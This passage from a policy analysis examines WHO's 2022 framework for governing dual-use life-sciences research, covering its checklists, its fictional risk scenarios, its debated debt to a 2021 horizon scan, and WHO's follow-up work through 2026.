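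Seven of these groups get their own checklist: governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and the private sector. Every checklist has the same six steps: collect information, identify values and goals, work out who else is involved, choose measures, carry them out and review the results. Many entries are questions, and WHO leaves readers to decide what to do about the answers. For example, governments ask themselves whether they have an inventory of dual-use research, and funders ask whether withholding results for fear of misuse harms researchers' careers.

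In the framework, WHO warns that rules based on lists of dangerous agents can quickly go out of date, one of the weaknesses that the horsepox project exposed in American policy. WHO also describes Canada's system, which requires anyone doing research to assess its dual-use risks, regardless of who funds it. This requirement addresses another gap that the horsepox project exposed, the American exemption for privately funded work.

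Seven fictional scenarios in an annex show how the advice might work in practice. They cover gene therapy, neurobiology, DNA synthesis, mutational scanning (testing the effects of many mutations), a mobile public health laboratory, gene drives and international work on dangerous pathogens.

In the gene therapy scenario, a scientist modifies a virus to carry a treatment into lung cancer cells and gives it two measles genes to help it get there. The immune systems of patients vaccinated against measles might attack the virus, so the scientist finds mutations that hide it from the immune system. Someone else could use the same mutations to make a measles virus that evades the vaccine. WHO asks whether a less dangerous virus would have worked, and how much detail the scientist should publish.

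In the more alarming DNA synthesis scenario, a graduate student orders viral DNA from the cheapest supplier, which does not belong to the industry's screening consortium. Five years later, another student finds the order in the laboratory's notes, places similar orders without telling the supervisor, and creates a version of a rabbit virus that is highly infectious to monkeys. This student then considers infecting themselves to see whether the virus also infects humans. WHO points out that the supervisor, the biosafety officer, the other people in the laboratory and the supplier all had chances to intervene.

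### Where the framework cites the scan

The framework's main text cites the scan four times, always in the section on problems and gaps rather than the sections on values, tools and checklists.

One citation supports a remark that cloud laboratories could give more people access to biotechnology. The remark is half a sentence in a passage about amateur biologists and new companies, and the subject does not come up again in the main text. The nearest thing to a safeguard is a question in the private-sector checklist, where WHO asks companies whether they can verify that a customer or an order is genuine. The question would suit a cloud laboratory well, but WHO seems to have had other businesses in mind, since its examples of companies that provide research services are gene synthesis firms, consultancies and suppliers of equipment and maintenance.

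The framework also cites the scan on misinformation, a much more prominent topic in the framework than cloud labs. All seven checklists include a question about what systems exist for dealing with it. However, the framework's discussion of misinformation, which runs to about two pages, cites the scan for only one sentence and relies mostly on WHO's own work on false information during health emergencies.

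The third citation is in a box listing some 30 documents and tools for identifying or managing dual-use research. The first step of every checklist refers to this box, so anyone who follows the steps will come across the scan. The scan lists subjects to watch, which is more helpful to a government or funder than to a scientist who wants to know whether a particular experiment is risky. That scientist would do better with the Dual-Use Quickscan, which is in the same box and was designed for that purpose.

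The last citation is in a box about foresight, where WHO presents the scan as an example of the method. WHO writes that an international group of experts identified 15 priority issues that deserve close attention, but it doesn't name any of them in the box or list them elsewhere in the framework.

The first three scenarios do not cite the scan either, although their subjects resemble items on its list. The DNA synthesis scenario, for example, fits the scan's entry on synthetic genomics platforms. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the danger was already well known in the field and gene synthesis companies had been screening orders through their consortium since 2009.

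Neurobiology is not among the six priorities that later publications clearly identify, though it could be one of the other nine. A simpler explanation for its place in the annex is the involvement of Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford, who sat on all five working groups that helped WHO write the framework. The scenario refers readers to a 2015 work of his for the history of misuse in neuroscience. Cloud labs and deep learning, which are definitely on the scan's list, did not get their own scenarios.

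### Whether the scan shaped the framework

The order of events matters here, because work on the framework was well advanced when the scan came out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March 2021 | First consultation, on the framework's scope, terminology and main elements |
| May to September 2021 | Three working groups meet, on values, tools and education |
| 7 September 2021 | Second consultation, on the three groups' recommendations |
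| 22 October 2021 | WHO publishes the scan |
| October 2021 to January 2022 | A fourth group writes a glossary and combines the earlier groups' work |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | A fifth group writes the scenarios |
| February 2022 | WHO posts a draft for three weeks of public comment |
| September 2022 | WHO publishes the framework |

The first three groups had therefore finished before the scan was published. It could still have influenced them, because some WHO staff worked on both projects. Ross, who helped prepare the scan, directed the framework. Rajatonirina coordinated it, and WHO thanks Ilchmann for technical advice. These three could have passed on the experts' conclusions while the groups were still meeting. The last two groups could have read the scan itself.

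Both documents also treat dual-use research as a problem that extends well beyond dangerous germs, into neuroscience, computing and other fields. This view is much broader than WHO's guidance of 2010, though the scan may not be the reason for the change.

But the framework traces the broader view to the US National Research Council's 2006 recommendation and to work from 2018 on the limits of the "dual use" concept. It cites a WHO meeting on foresight, held on 13 July 2021, for its list of fields now merging with biology, such as AI, automation and nanotechnology. Ross's unit was clearly thinking along these lines before the scan appeared. The scan and the framework may resemble each other because the same people produced them at the same time.

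The strongest evidence against a large influence is that the framework's methodology section doesn't mention the scan. The section lists the 2020 dialogues, the two consultations, the five working groups, the public comments and the outside reviewers, as well as several earlier WHO publications, including the 2010 guidance, the laboratory biosafety manual and reports on AI and human genome editing. Kemp is not among the many people WHO thanks. The framework's main author was Tuerlings, who had led WHO's earlier project on the subject.

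The framework draws much more heavily on the report on genome editing than on the scan. WHO credits that report with "critical elements in terms of approach and process", quotes its account of good governance at length and bases the nine values and principles on it. All four citations of the scan are in a section that, according to a footnote, draws directly on the first three groups' reports. Those groups had stopped work a month before the scan was published, so WHO may well have added the citations while editing.

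The scan's publication cannot have prompted WHO's 2022 framework, because WHO was already consulting people about the framework's scope in March 2021, seven months before the scan came out. In one of the scan's 15 priorities, the experts complained that there was no global framework for governing dual-use research of concern, and a year later WHO published what it called the first "global, technical and normative framework" in this area. At most, their complaint gave WHO another reason to finish the framework.

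There is a better case that foresight as a practice influenced the framework. WHO recommends horizon scans and similar methods in several places, and wants the governance of research to be "anticipatory". It also describes the seven scenarios as a foresight exercise to test the framework against different possible futures. The scan played a modest role by helping to show that a method WHO was recommending could produce results. The documents do not show that the experts' particular priorities determined the framework's values, tools or checklists.

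The framework had one advantage over the scanning exercises, which was that its working groups included people based in Africa (Algeria, Tunisia, Namibia and South Africa) and Asia (India, Pakistan, China and Malaysia). The group that chose the companion scan's final list included nobody based in Africa. If the dual-use scan had a similar imbalance, WHO was probably right not to base the agenda on it alone.

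### What WHO has done since 2022

When the framework was published, most of the practical work was still to be done. WHO called the framework a starting point and promised toolkits to help countries adapt it. WHO has since piloted it in Uganda and set up a group of outside advisers, known as TAG-RULS DUR.

WHO's Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences has 20 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years, according to WHO's page on the group. They include biosafety specialists, lawyers, epidemiologists and Maxwell Otim Onapa, a commissioner in the Ugandan government. At least four had sat on the framework's working groups. The group first met on 24 January 2024, and again in April, June and October of that year and on 22 January 2025.

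The advisers' work overlaps with the scan's. WHO asks them to identify gaps and challenges and to recommend priorities for anticipating and preventing biological risks, and it looked for expertise in foresight, among other fields, when choosing them. Unlike a single survey, a standing group can revise its views when something new turns up, and WHO can ask it what to do about a problem as well as which problems matter. But 20 appointed advisers who meet and talk are more exposed to the social pressures that anonymous scoring is meant to reduce, so the group cannot fully replace another scan.

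The advisers also contributed to WHO's February 2026 questions and answers on dual-use research. This document supplements the framework but does not mention the scan. It covers in more detail some groups that the framework had treated briefly, such as laboratory leaders, young people and scientists who work on defences against biological weapons.

In the 2022 framework, WHO listed biodefence laboratories among the places where risks can arise and noted that research on defences may itself pose a dual-use dilemma. WHO later wrote that the framework "does not explicitly refer to biodefense research", which is not quite right. But the framework has no checklist for these laboratories, so it was useful for WHO to add that the existing checklists apply to biodefence research too.

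Progress on the promised tools has been mixed. WHO now offers an online course on dual-use research and recommends it to governments and research institutions. A tool for putting the framework into practice and evaluating the results was still "forthcoming" in February 2026, more than three years after the framework came out. Without such a tool, WHO will find it hard to tell whether countries that adopt the guidance become any safer.

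Progress with publishers has also been slow. The framework gave them a checklist in 2022, with questions about how they identify risky manuscripts and whether they might delay publication. WHO met publishers on 30 September 2025 to discuss the same problems. Four months later, WHO acknowledged that there was still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that journals' practices were inconsistent.

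Some experts wanted more than better guidance. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, published in *Science* in December 2022, Pannu and colleagues criticised gaps in oversight, mainly in the United States, and called for a policy reset and for countries to bring their rules closer together. They were not hostile to WHO's project. Two of them, Anita Cicero and Megan Palmer, had been in the framework's working groups, and WHO later appointed Cicero and another co-author, Marc Lipsitch, to its advisory group. WHO doesn't appear to have replied directly, and the nearest thing to an answer was the US government's short-lived 2024 policy.

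WHO does not appear to have repeated the dual-use scan. Its 2023 horizon scan, *2023 emerging technologies and scientific innovations*, was meant to identify innovations that could improve global health. A technology can be on both kinds of list, since a new way to deliver drugs might also help someone deliver a toxin. But experts asked what could do the most good will not necessarily think about misuse, so the 2023 scan cannot serve as an update of the 2021 list.

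The review of the framework would be a natural time for a new horizon scan. WHO promised to examine the evidence on managing biological risks and new developments in science and technology about three to five years after publication. That period began in September 2025 and ends in September 2027.
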